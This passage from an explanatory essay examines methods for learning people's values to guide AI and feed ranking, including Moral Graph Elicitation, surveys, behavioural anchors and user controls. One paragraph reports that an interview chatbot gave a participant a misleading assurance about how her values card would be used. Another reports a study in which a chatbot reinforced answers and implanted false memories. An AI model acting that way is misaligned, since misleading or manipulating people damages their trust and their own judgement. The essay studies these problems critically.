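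This argument works well for honest people who have recently been persuaded of something. It offers less protection against liars, who can invent a history or have a chatbot write one. It also doesn't protect against slow influence, because someone who has followed a manipulated habit for two years will have plenty of real occasions to describe.

### From interviews to a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure called Moral Graph Elicitation, with funding from OpenAI. They wanted to find out which values should guide a chatbot, so the interviews began with a question someone might put to ChatGPT and asked what it should consider when answering. A chatbot based on GPT-4 conducted the interviews, using four lines of questioning:

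- **Similar choices.** It usually began by asking what the person attends to when choosing by the value in question.
- **The underlying good.** If the person gave a rule or slogan, it could ask what good thing the rule protects.
- **Personal history.** If the person couldn't answer, it could ask for a story about a time when they lived by the value.
- **Role models.** If they had no story, it could ask about someone they admire and what that person would attend to.

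The chatbot then checked that the policies weren't merely instrumental and wrote a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. A card called "Honest Exchange" lists precise phrasings, details that do justice to a topic, and openings for the other person to share what they know. Another card about honesty, "Embodied Authenticity", lists bodily sensations that show whether the speaker means what they are saying. The format makes clear that these are different values. Participants could edit a card until they were satisfied.

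The next stage collected judgements about which values are wiser. One value counts as wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against further concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people moving from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. In one story, a parent who used to focus on instilling discipline realises that sparking a child's curiosity is a better way to bring about the sense of achievement that discipline was meant to bring. When enough participants agreed that the parent had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the discipline card to the curiosity card. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

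An earlier account of the same trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, adds that the researchers dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. The graph therefore contains no recommendation where people disagreed.

To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from other cards that score highly. In simplified form,

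score of a card = 1 + 0.85 × (sum of the scores passed on by less wise cards),

where a card with several outgoing arrows splits its score evenly between them, and 0.85 is a commonly used setting. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. B scores 1, A scores 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57. A and D have one arrow each, so a simple count would tie them, but PageRank puts D first because it beat a card that had itself beaten another.

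This assumes that wisdom is transitive, so that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for one such step and say the assumption needs more testing.

### What 500 Americans made of it

The trial recruited 500 people who were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions: a Christian girl asking about an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values, after the researchers merged duplicates, and 100 arrows. (The institute's earlier account mentions only 71 potential arrows with enough votes to consider, of which disagreement eliminated two.)

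The interviews produced a values card for 97% of participants, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. When people saw where their value had ended up in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe this result as people endorsing the winning value over their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can think the outcome is fair and still prefer their own value.

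The researchers also ran two comparison studies of 300 people each on pol.is, a platform where participants vote on one another's statements. Participants in the graph trial gave higher ratings on every relevant survey question. Some of the difference may come from their long conversation with an attentive chatbot, regardless of how their answers were used. The institute expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has real consequences that some people dislike.

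Klingefjord and colleagues also looked for signs that the method identifies expertise. They found 60 conversations in which someone had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them, or about 13. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The result covers only one value on one question, and treating it as a sign of expertise assumes that the most common value among people with the experience is the expert one.

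Participants were just as likely to approve a card from a different question (38.3%) as one from the question they had chosen (38.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. But it could also mean that the cards were so agreeable that people approved of them in any context. Including a few deliberately unsuitable cards would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

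### The robustness claim

Klingefjord and colleagues call a method robust if a resourceful outsider would struggle to push the results towards values they chose. To test this, they had a language model rate how ideological each participant's opening answer was, then compared the ratings with how well participants felt the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. They found no correlation. They count this as evidence of robustness, because one might expect strongly ideological people to resent the process as an attempt to convert them.

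However, the trial didn't expose anyone to persuasion, so it couldn't measure resistance to it. An ideological participant may feel well represented because the chatbot found a deeper value behind their slogan, or because it restated the slogan in gentler words. The paper also claims robustness only for well-meaning participants.

A direct test would show a persuasive campaign to a random half of the participants a week before their interviews. If the campaign moved 20% of opening answers in its direction but only 2% of the finished cards, the interviews would be removing most of its influence. If it moved 18% of the cards, most of its influence would remain, in different words. Asking for personal stories is supposed to protect against this, but the chatbot in the trial was told to do so only when people couldn't answer more general questions. A robustness test should require everyone to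 describe at least two specific occasions.

### How the interviewer can supply the answer

Klingefjord and colleagues published the full transcript of the interview whose opening answer their model rated most ideological. The participant wrote that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When asked about a difficult decision of her own, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian, but said she would have had an abortion. She had since matured in her faith and changed her mind, a history that a survey about abortion would miss.

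The chatbot then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She approved it for Christians only, because encouraging people to follow other religions would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone, and asked whether she was satisfied. She said no. It asked again, this time only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

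The chatbot's assurance was misleading, because the project was collecting cards for a graph meant to guide a model that everyone would use. The card as shown also left out her condition. Her conviction was about what is true for everybody, which Edelman's definition does not count as a value, so the interview had no good way to record it. The institute acknowledges that a rule doesn't always have a value beneath it, and says the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person. The resulting card may describe something the person sincerely values without explaining the opinion they started with.

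People also tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, a habit that *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as common in surveys on subjects from politics to personality. This habit may have affected the merging of duplicate cards. When the software found an existing card that seemed to match a participant's own, the participant saw that card and was asked how well it represented them. The researchers report that 95% felt well represented by their merged value. To find out how much of this came from the tendency to agree, they could show some people a card that is wrong in an important respect and count how many accept it.

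Interviewers can also alter what people remember. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of which contained false details, such as a car, though the robbers had arrived on foot. The questions came from a written survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. A control group skipped this stage. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people reported as memories.

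| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The researchers had told the language-model chatbot to agree with and reinforce people's answers, so the result shows the danger of doing that, but not how large the effect would be for AI interviewers in general. The memories also concerned a video, not the participants' own choices. But the values chatbot did something similar when it opened its replies with a flattering summary of what the participant seemed to value. An interviewer can reduce this risk by first asking people to describe past occasions in their own words, and summarising only at the end.

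GPT-4's stories about growing wiser raise the same concern, because Klingefjord and colleagues designed them to make each change seem like a plausible gain. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by giving some participants the original stories and others equally persuasive stories with the change reversed, such as one about a parent who moves from curiosity to discipline.

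### Whether people know why they chose

Even with a perfect interviewer, the method depends on people knowing what they attended to. *Stranger than Fiction* recounts a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair furthest to their right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

People can also explain choices they never made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, and participants then gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this failure to notice the swap choice blindness, and *People confabulate with high confidence* notes that researchers have since found it in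 political and moral judgements.

The effect can last beyond the conversation. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers secretly altered some of the answers people had given to a questionnaire. When participants didn't notice an alteration, 68% of their answers on a later memory questionnaire had moved toward the altered version. Only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. If someone accepts an inaccurate values card without noticing the error, the card might therefore influence what they later remember valuing.

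The best evidence on the other side is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine features, then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Excluding people who had used only one feature lowered these figures only slightly. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

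People can often report what mattered to them, at least when they have just made many similar choices and someone gives them a list of possible reasons. Edelman's interview is harder, because people have to recall single occasions from weeks or months ago and name the reasons themselves. As the stockings study shows, such interviews are also likely to miss influences that people didn't notice. A person may accurately report looking for durability without knowing that the shop's layout decided which pair they bought. An interview about a feed therefore needs to be read alongside a record of what was on the screen.

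A team can also check whether interviews predict later behaviour. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) used role-playing games to learn about people's attitudes to privacy. A few days later, participants answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer to get half off their next purchase, and the researchers compared the answers with a language model's predictions. Values cards could be tested the same way, preferably against real choices. A card that predicts no better than the person's age and click history has added little.

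### Who can answer, and at what cost

A person who shows care by turning up with soup may have a clear attentional policy but be unable to put it into words. The follow-up questions are meant to help them describe it, but chatbots don't always ask good ones. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) lists generic questions and limited sensitivity among the problems reported in two studies. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) describes an experiment in which human interviewers relayed follow-up questions written by an AI. The interviewers worried about harmful phrasing, unequal participation, missed nonverbal cues, and who would be accountable if an interview hurt someone.

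Li (2026) warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that methods relying on people to express their values may deepen existing inequalities, because some communities have better support for doing so. Li cites a study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI, and their rules differed from those of developers. A team should therefore check who drops out, who gives short answers, and whose cards the software merges into someone else's.

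The interview would also be hard to run at scale. The trial used about 35,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, per participant. That costs little for one interview, but people's time is scarcer. Interviewing a billion users for fifteen minutes each would take 250 million hours, and they would have to repeat the interview as their values changed. Edelman instead hopes that tens of thousands of automated interviews would teach researchers to infer values from data that is easier to collect. A platform could start by asking a few thousand users what they were looking for when they opened the app on particular evenings. It could then check which patterns in its logs distinguish the evenings when they were acting on a value from those when they were passing the time.

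### When hardship or a platform has shaped the history

People may also come to want only what their circumstances allow. Philosophers call these wants adaptive preferences. The political theorist Jon Elster explored them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in India, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, because she took this to be how things were.

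Adaptive preferences are harder to detect with Edelman's interview than Janet's situation is. Janet knows that her job is bad, but after twenty years there she might instead have come to believe that enduring it is part of being a good mother. She could then describe many occasions, give diffuse reasons and refuse to let a clone take her place, and the interviewer would class her endurance as a value. If asked whether she wished she'd had other options, she might sincerely say no.

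A platform can have the same effect. Someone who has spent years posting holiday photographs may now walk through a city looking for views that will do well online, and feel that this is part of who they are. They did make those past choices, but the platform's ranking system influenced them. Interviews about past choices may therefore reveal preferences that the system itself shaped, and a system built on those interviews could cause lock-in by holding people to habits they formed because of hardship or an earlier ranking.

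An interviewer can ask when the person adopted a policy, what else was happening then, and which alternatives they had seen someone like them choose. If many users adopted the same policy soon after a change in the ranking, a team has reason to investigate. The team can also compare people in hardship with people of similar background who had more options. These checks don't settle individual cases. A poor person may value thrift for its own sake, and an analyst who dismisses that value because of the person's income is paternalistic. Nussbaum proposes a list of capabilities that everyone should have, such as bodily health and control over one's environment. This gives the analyst a standard that doesn't depend on what people have learned to accept, but people who reject the list will reasonably ask who chose it.

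The interview may also shape people's values. Kanwal and Tran argue that interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them. In the 2023 account of the trial, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. They may have discovered something they already valued, or settled on an attractive description while talking to the chatbot. Interviewing them again after a few months, without showing them the old card, would help distinguish these two explanations.

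### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach beyond interviews. It argues for "thick models of value", which build in some account of what values are and how they relate to each other. The name comes from a philosophical distinction between thin concepts such as "good", which only evaluate, and thick concepts such as "cruel", which also describe what they evaluate.

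Asking people what they attended to in past choices differs from two other approaches. One is to use preference models, which record rankings without reasons, so someone who puts their career before relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. The other is to write values down as ordinary text, such as an instruction to be helpful. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, that instruction doesn't settle whether helping means providing them or refusing to. Free text can also include slogans, and suggestions that a chatbot made and the user merely accepted.

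Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say. A model might accept only criteria that people regard as part of living well, as values cards do. It might also require that a value be connected to a real practice, prove useful in many situations, or correct an omission in an earlier value. If a user asked for help with healthy living, an assistant using such a model would ask what they care about in health. If they said they cared about enjoying physical activity, the assistant wouldn't simply optimise their blood test results.

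The comparison with grammar understates how much the format excludes. The Christian participant's belief that her faith is true for everyone was central to how she wanted the chatbot to behave, and the values card had no place for it. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that a thick model has to take a stance on what values are, but people whose deepest commitments are political or religious may regard that stance as partisan. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a more moderate view, arguing that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences remain useful evidence about values even though systems shouldn't treat them as the goal. On this view, a recommender's developers could keep its behavioural data and use interviews to interpret it.

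There is little published criticism of thick models specifically. A short forum post, *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, praises the work on moral graphs but doubts that it will contribute much to AI alignment. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Their main example of gathering values from people is the 2023 trial.

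No second trial with people seems to have followed. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues said they were training a model on a larger moral graph and would soon know whether users preferred that model. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a grant of $5,550 to generate synthetic data and fine-tune an open model, and the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* lists a large synthetic moral graph as work in progress. A synthetic graph may help train a model, but it can't resolve the open questions about the interviews, such as whether people's cards stay the same from month to month or predict their later choices.

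## Adding surveys, return visits and direct user control

Fifteen-minute interviews can't guide a feed that ranks more than a thousand candidates every time someone opens it. A platform also needs evidence that it can collect from millions of people, or collect from some and use to make predictions about the rest. It can ask short survey questions, watch for rare but deliberate feedback, check who comes back, or let users say what they want to see.

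Platforms publish little about how well this works. The best overview is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues held a day-long workshop with 18 people from seven major platforms, three universities and an institute, then matched what they heard with public statements and leaked company documents.

### Surveys and the people who ignore them

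In an item survey, a platform asks a user about one post or video, for instance whether it was worth their time. Platforms usually choose the users and items at random, whereas engagement data come mostly from a small group of very active people. A survey can also distinguish between the different motives behind a like. Someone who likes a photograph of a singer at the Grammys may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

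But choosing people at random doesn't produce a random set of answers, because people decide whether to reply. Suppose a platform surveys 500 satisfied users, of whom 4% answer, and 500 dissatisfied users, of whom 1% answer. It receives 20 satisfied answers and 5 dissatisfied ones, and concludes that 80% of its users are satisfied when only 50% are. Surveying a million people at the same response rates would make the platform more confident in the same wrong figure.

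The standard repair is to weight each answer by 1 divided by the response rate, so that it counts for all the people it represents:

- satisfied: 20 answers × 1/0.04 = 500 people
- dissatisfied: 5 answers × 1/0.01 = 500 people

The estimate is now 500/1,000, or 50%. But the platform doesn't know which of the users who didn't answer are dissatisfied, so it can't calculate these two response rates directly. Analysts estimate the rates from traits they can see, such as age, country and frequency of visits. That works only if satisfied and dissatisfied people with the same traits are equally likely to answer. A better check is to pick a small random group of people who ignored the survey and pay them to complete it.

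Weighting also makes the estimate more sensitive to chance. In the example, five people represent 500. If three people had replied instead of five, the estimate would have been 63%, and if seven had replied, it would have been 42%. People who have already quit the platform receive no survey, so no weight can represent them.

### Predicting answers for everyone else

Surveys cover far too few items to rank a feed directly, so platforms use the answers they have to train a model. The model learns to predict a user's answer about an item from features of the item, the user and the user's engagement with the item. The platform can then predict an answer for any user and any item, and add it to the ranking formula with its own weight, as it does with a predicted like. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using item surveys, and YouTube has said publicly that it predicts survey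 responses for everyone.

One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in those answers. They may still improve a ranking across billions of impressions, but they are a poor guide to what one person thinks of one video. Accuracy also varies by subject, so a model that works for cat videos may fail for political ones, and the platform may then have to collect more answers about politics.

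The model inherits any bias in its training data. If it learns from the 25 unweighted answers above, it will overestimate everyone's satisfaction. Ranking by its predictions also favours items that it overrates, so a team should judge the new ranking by new survey answers, never by the model's scores.

### What the question measures

Workshop participants had often found that people answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. They also struggled to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, since "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube dealt with this by using mostly superlatives as answer options, up to "absolutely outstanding".

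Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can exploit this sensitivity by trying different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its existing measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may be a good policy, but answers to a question chosen this way aren't independent evidence that users want it.

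Survey answers can also differ from behaviour because of noise alone. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of measuring attitudes to risk: asking people to choose between gambles and asking them to value each one. Earlier researchers had taken disagreement between the two as a sign that people's preferences were unstable. Under the paper's basic assumptions, a stable preference requires only that both methods favour the same option more than half the time. By that standard, someone who picks a documentary over a prank video in 60% of sessions and prefers it in 90% of surveys may have one stable preference.

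O'Donoghue and colleagues could not rule out stable preferences in 80–90% of the past experiments they examined. But when they linked each person's choices to that person's own valuations and made stronger assumptions, they rejected stability in about 80% of the groupings they tested, and the differences had no consistent direction. A platform should therefore compare clicks and answers from the same people, and ask some of them the same question twice to see how much their answers vary.

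The timing of a survey also matters. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of what they watched over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well it matches their goals. This could catch regret that a question asked right after a video would miss. But it shares the weakness of the final objective, because a month of recommendations may have changed the person who is answering.

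Questions about the whole service, or about life in general, are not sensitive enough for most decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically shift measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual formula, a reliable test for an effect of 0.05 needs about 6,300 answers in each group, and an effect of 0.01 needs 25 times as many. Narrow questions are more sensitive. When Instagram hid like counts in one study, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general well-being didn't change.

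### Anchoring clicks to one trusted signal

A platform that can't ask enough people might get more out of the behaviour it already records. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as a hidden variable V, equal to 1 if the user valued an item and 0 if not. They then choose an anchor variable, one observed behaviour whose link to value they are willing to assume, and use it to work out what the other behaviours reveal. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button on notifications, and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value:

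P(V = 1 | "See less often") = 0

An invented example shows the idea. Suppose users press the button on 1% of all notifications, and the analyst assumes that they value half of them. Every press falls in the other half, so users press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value. Now suppose that they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they have liked. Then 0.2/2, or 10%, of the liked notifications were unwanted, and

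P(V = 1 | like) = 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9.

If the analyst changes the assumed half to another share, all the results shift but their order stays the same.

This simple version assumes that behaviours are related only through value. When Milli and colleagues tried it, almost every behaviour came out with a negative probability. People often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. If they press the button on 3% of the notifications they open, the formula gives 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. The full method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which behaviours affect which others, and includes arrows from opening and clicking to the button. It makes three assumptions about the anchor:

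- Whatever else the user did, the anchor carries some information about value.
- No other behaviour depends on the anchor, which is plausible if pressing the button is the last thing a user does.
- Once someone has pressed the button, knowing whether they first opened or clicked the notification adds nothing about whether they valued it.

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data on how millions of users interacted with algorithmically selected notifications. The table shows some of the results.

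| Behaviour | Estimated probability that the user valued the item |
|---|---|
| Clicked it in the notifications tab | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0.77 |
| Stayed more than 6 seconds | 0.80 |
| Followed the link | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.93 |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 0.95 |

The model can also let the effect of one behaviour depend on another, which a fixed weight on each behaviour can't do. When the user opened the notification from the home screen, a long stay in the app raised the probability from 0.69 to 0.91. When they clicked it in the notifications tab, and so were already in the app, a long stay made almost no difference (0.64 against 0.65).

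The figure for replies is a concern for anyone who wants to use this method. Someone who enjoys an argument, or can't resist one, has little reason to press "See less often", so the anchor can't detect that kind of unwanted engagement. Epstein and colleagues later found that replies on X carried almost no information about people's values. Their study covered feeds and used a different notion of value, but the results differ enough that a team should check the anchor against surveys.

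The method is also partly circular, because it relies on an assumption about how often Twitter's existing algorithm picks notifications that users value. To estimate how opening and clicking relate to value, Milli and colleagues compared notifications sent at random with those the algorithm selected. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the selected ones. If people click 2% of the random notifications and 5% of the selected ones, the click rate must be 2% for unwanted notifications and 8% for valued ones, since the two rates average 5%. A selected notification that is clicked is therefore valued with probability 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. But if the algorithm had only learned to pick more tempting notifications, the method would still count the extra clicks as evidence of value. The researchers warn about this and call the step a heuristic.

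They checked whether the results looked sensible, and left comparison with survey answers as a further test. They deliberately reported no engagement figures, since engagement can't validate a measure of value that differs from it. A positive anchor, such as a like, would still need such checks, because Twitter users sometimes liked a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

### Who comes back, and when

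In the two-system model, the length of a session reflects both impulse and lasting value. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to separate the two by looking at when people return. They assume that a session driven by impulse makes people more likely to return soon, but that this effect fades quickly, while the effect of a worthwhile session lasts longer.

Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. A user's rate of visits is

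μ + sum over past sessions of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)),

where μ is the rate at which they would visit anyway and s is the time since each session. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the further visits that the session is expected to trigger directly, through impulse and through value. The numbers b₁ and b₂ set how fast the two effects fade, with b₁ larger than b₂. Suppose that time is in days, both a's are 0.25, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1.

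| Time since the session | Added visits per day from impulse | Added visits per day from value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Half a day | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| One day | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Two days | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

In this example, most early returns come from impulse and most later ones from value. To connect returns with content, the model describes each item by a list of numbers and averages these lists across each session. Each user has two hidden lists, one for what they find moreish and one for what they find useful. The better a session matches either list, the larger the corresponding a. Fitting the model means finding the user's two lists and the fading rates that make their actual visit times most likely. The platform can then rank items only by how well they match the usefulness list.

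Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will identify both lists under certain conditions. The two effects must fade at different speeds, and the sessions must cover a wide enough range of content. What the user sees also must not depend on the timing of their earlier visits. Ordinary feeds break this last condition whenever they update recommendations after a visit, so a platform would probably need to randomise part of what it shows.

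The researchers tested the method on artificial data from their own model, with 1,000 items and one simulated user. It recovered the hidden lists well when impulse faded much faster than value, and badly when both faded at the same rate. Ranking by the estimated usefulness list reached the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by engagement reached little more than half of that maximum when the two lists were even slightly opposed, but came closer to it when most of the available items were useful.

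The amount of data required is a practical obstacle. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, or about a million sessions. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce them. *System-2 Recommenders* suggests pooling data from people whose behaviour is similar, which would make the method feasible but less personal. Nobody had tried the model on a real platform when the paper appeared.

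Return visits are harder than clicks to win with a lurid headline, but they don't always show value. People with a long-term addiction, which the model leaves out, come back whatever their last session was like. Others may return because all their friends are there, like the students who would have paid for everyone to quit TikTok. Optimising return visits would also make the system plan over a longer period, so they are safer as a check on a ranking than as the system's objective.

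### Letting users steer the feed

Controls let people state a preference that their past behaviour contradicts. People can also use them to express meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone who has never watched long history videos can ask for them because they would like to become a person who does.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a recommender that accepts such requests in plain language. It adds a term to the usual ranking formula:

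score = usual score + w × (how well the item fits the request)

Having a language model judge how well each of billions of items fits every new request would be too slow. The researchers instead had a language model make 220,000 of these judgements about films in advance, and trained two smaller models to imitate them. One turns a request into a list of numbers and the other does the same for each film, so that multiplying the two lists approximates the language model's judgement. The films' lists can be computed beforehand, so only the request needs processing when the user types it. This lets the system search the whole catalogue, whereas many earlier prototypes could only reorder a short list that the engagement model had already picked.

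In a simulation, a language model played a user trying to turn one person's film recommendations into another's. Filters for genre and decade closed most of the gap between the two sets, and plain-language requests closed roughly 30–45% of what remained.

The researchers then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each spent eight minutes using only the filters and eight using the filters and plain language. On a seven-point scale, adding plain language raised average ratings of control from 4.4 to 5.4 and satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. With plain language, participants marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting, compared with 14% with filters alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. One participant began with a detailed request, then made it vaguer, explaining, "I don't want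 to just be given exactly what I want".

This is promising evidence for a film site, but weaker evidence for a social feed, where people arrive with no plan and may not want to type. The participants were film enthusiasts paid to use the controls, and w was 0.995, so the request almost entirely determined the ranking. A commercial platform might choose a much smaller weight.

Feeling in control is also different from being in control. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing raised satisfaction, and other work in which users didn't notice the large effects of controls that worked. Because a satisfaction score can't show that a control works, a platform should measure how much of the unwanted material disappears after a request and whether it returns over the following weeks.

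Meta now offers such controls on a large scale. Design Compass' *Instagram Launches Reels Algorithm Adjustment Feature* (2025) describes "Your Algorithm", introduced on 10 December 2025 for Reels, Instagram's short videos. The feature shows users an AI-written summary of the topics they seem to like, based on their viewing and reactions, and lets them ask for more or less of each. This partly meets Ashton and Franklin's demand that systems show people what they have inferred. Meta extended the feature to everyone using the app in English in January 2026. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, the reporter added snowboarding and saw the feed adjust quickly, although it labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. Users could not ask for fewer adverts. Social Media Today's *instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all english speaking users* was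 more sceptical, saying the feature gives people "at least the illusion" of influence.

Meta's *User Control* also lists "Dear Algo", another way to ask for more or less of a topic, along with custom feeds on Threads and tabs for friends' activity. In *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences*, Feng, Koo and colleagues (2024) watched 24 people browse their feeds. Many of them wanted feeds built around people they cared about, which the friends tabs provide.

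Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users used earlier controls, apart from following accounts. Feng and colleagues list reasons from previous research: people don't know the controls exist, find them cumbersome, or see no point in using them. Carroll and colleagues, citing work by Mozilla, add that existing controls often fail even when people do use them. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons.

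Low use of a setting doesn't show that people are content with the default. A 2021 Meta document found that 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The platform's choice of default affected both figures, so neither measures how many users want like counts hidden, and the 0.72% doesn't prove that users don't care.

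Even a rarely used control can improve everyone's feed. Facebook trained a model on lightweight negative feedback, such as clicking the X on a post, and used its predictions to rank posts. In 2022 it found that "worth your time" survey scores rose by 3.3% and that viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Some people use reports and blocks to push down others' posts, so platforms cap how much these signals count.

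### Paying people to find out what they want

All these methods work less well when the option is new. Few users who have never tried a feed without reposts can say how much they would value one, and a survey gives them no reason to find out. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) examines whether payments can solve this problem.

Camara and colleagues start from a classic method for learning what people would pay. Each participant names a maximum price, the organiser draws a price at random, and the participant buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than their maximum. Naming their true maximum is the best strategy, but only people who know their maximum can follow it. The researchers add an earlier stage, in which participants predict the average price that the group will name and earn larger rewards for more accurate predictions.

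Paying people to predict the group's average can lead them to work out what a product is worth to them. If learning their own true value would help them predict the average, a large enough prize makes it worth learning. The prices they name may still differ from what the product is really worth to them, but these errors are then unrelated to one another and cancel out in a large group.

The first theorem is about estimating the average value of a product across a population. A game like this can have several equilibria, meaning stable patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In favourable equilibria, as the group grows, the estimate becomes as good as if everyone had known their value and reported it truthfully. In every equilibrium, it is at least as good as the estimate of someone who knew the beliefs participants shared at the start but could not ask the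 participants anything.

The second theorem shows that no mechanism can guarantee even the weaker standard in every equilibrium for estimates that differ meaningfully from an average. This probably rules out such guarantees for estimates of how many people would buy at a given price, or which price would earn the most. For example, a platform could learn the average value of a feed without reposts, but would have no comparable guarantee about how many users would pay five dollars a month for it.

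A third theorem covers a group choosing between two options. With suitable payments, the group picks the more valuable option in favourable equilibria, and in every equilibrium it does at least as well as if it had picked the option that looked better at the start. Under stronger assumptions, a simple version is enough, in which members bet on the margin of the vote and then vote by majority rule.

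The theorems allow the organiser to recruit any number of people and pay them any amount. They also assume that each person can learn, at some finite cost, how much something is worth to them. This second assumption is reasonable for a product someone can test for a week, but less so for a feed whose effect on their friendships may take years to appear. The method best suits occasional large decisions, such as choosing a default for everyone, and would be far too expensive for ranking posts.

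### What other signals cost in engagement

Engagement ranking keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. But the chronological feed also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the normal ranking had included quality checks.

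It is more useful to compare engagement ranking with and without additional signals. Cunningham and colleagues collected several examples of this comparison, and the early results were often misleading.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube added watch time to clicks in 2012 | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | After three months it had recovered and passed the comparison group |
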